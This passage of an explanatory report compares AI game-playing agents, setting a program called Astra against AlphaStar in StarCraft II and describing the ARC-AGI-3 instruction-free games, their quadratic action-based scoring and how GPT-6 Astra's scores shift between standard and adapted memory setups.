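No language-model agent has matched AlphaStar's level in a published test. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster by playing people, while JEV-Star and the programs in *Compiled Agency* played only the game's built-in opponents. *Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier, specially trained language models had played about as well as people in the Gold league, four leagues below Grandmaster.

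Beating the "very hard" opponent is weak evidence of Grandmaster strength. An agent that Mathieu and colleagues trained only to imitate people also usually beat it, but even their best offline agent would be expected to win only about one game in 3,000 against the finished AlphaStar, based on Elo ratings.

Astra's best program may be much stronger than that, since it also beat the strongest cheating computer opponent in all 16 games. But that opponent can't study a program's weaknesses between games, as the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row could. Until someone tests Astra's programs against strong players, there is no good way to tell how close they are to AlphaStar.

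Astra needed far less practice than AlphaStar. Its programs averaged 14.3 wins out of 16 against "Elite" within the first hour of a session, whereas AlphaStar trained for 44 days. But Astra started with knowledge of programming and probably of StarCraft II strategy, so this comparison doesn't show how quickly it could learn a completely new game.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which develops tests of reasoning, created such games for its benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at least six levels. The agent receives no instructions and has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is. It can use up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any square, which makes at most

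$$5 + 1 + 64^2 = 4{,}102$$

possible actions. The designers kept the controls simple so that the difficulty would lie in the rules. They also checked that an agent pressing things at random for a million steps wouldn't get past any level except the introductory one.

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed on their first try. *Schema* (2026) explains that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as people did gets a quarter of the credit. Thinking carries no penalty, because the game changes only when the agent acts.

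*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI in an early preview of the benchmark, a reinforcement learner, scored 12.58 per cent. When the full version came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading language models scored below 1 per cent.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with an adapted one (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent, which also required the adapted setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). With the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

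The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly warns against treating the scores as results of the same test. But the games and available actions were identical, so the gap of 30 points or more shows how much an agent's performance can depend on the software that manages its memory.

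Astra took notes on where objects were, which controls moved them and what it planned to do next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs that imitated the games after a short period of play. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, combat and the guards' movements, then checked its predictions against what happened. With the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

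A much smaller model can also do well by writing code. ARC Prize (2026) describes an entry from Tufa Labs that treats each game as a programming problem, and Faisal reports that the team later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent. But not all good models can play unfamiliar games well yet. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scores 81.7 per cent on the previous benchmark's static puzzles but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

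These results show that an agent can learn in a single session what a new set of actions does, without any training on that game. However, the model already had extensive training on other things, possibly including similar puzzles. *Schema* counts 55 games in the set that ARC Prize used for these scores, so Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 for a human participant.

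ARC Prize cautions that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so an agent can be confident about a rule after testing it once or twice. A command on a company's network, by contrast, may have an effect days later on a computer the agent can't observe. A mistake in ARC-AGI-3 wastes at most a few actions, and some games let the agent undo it.
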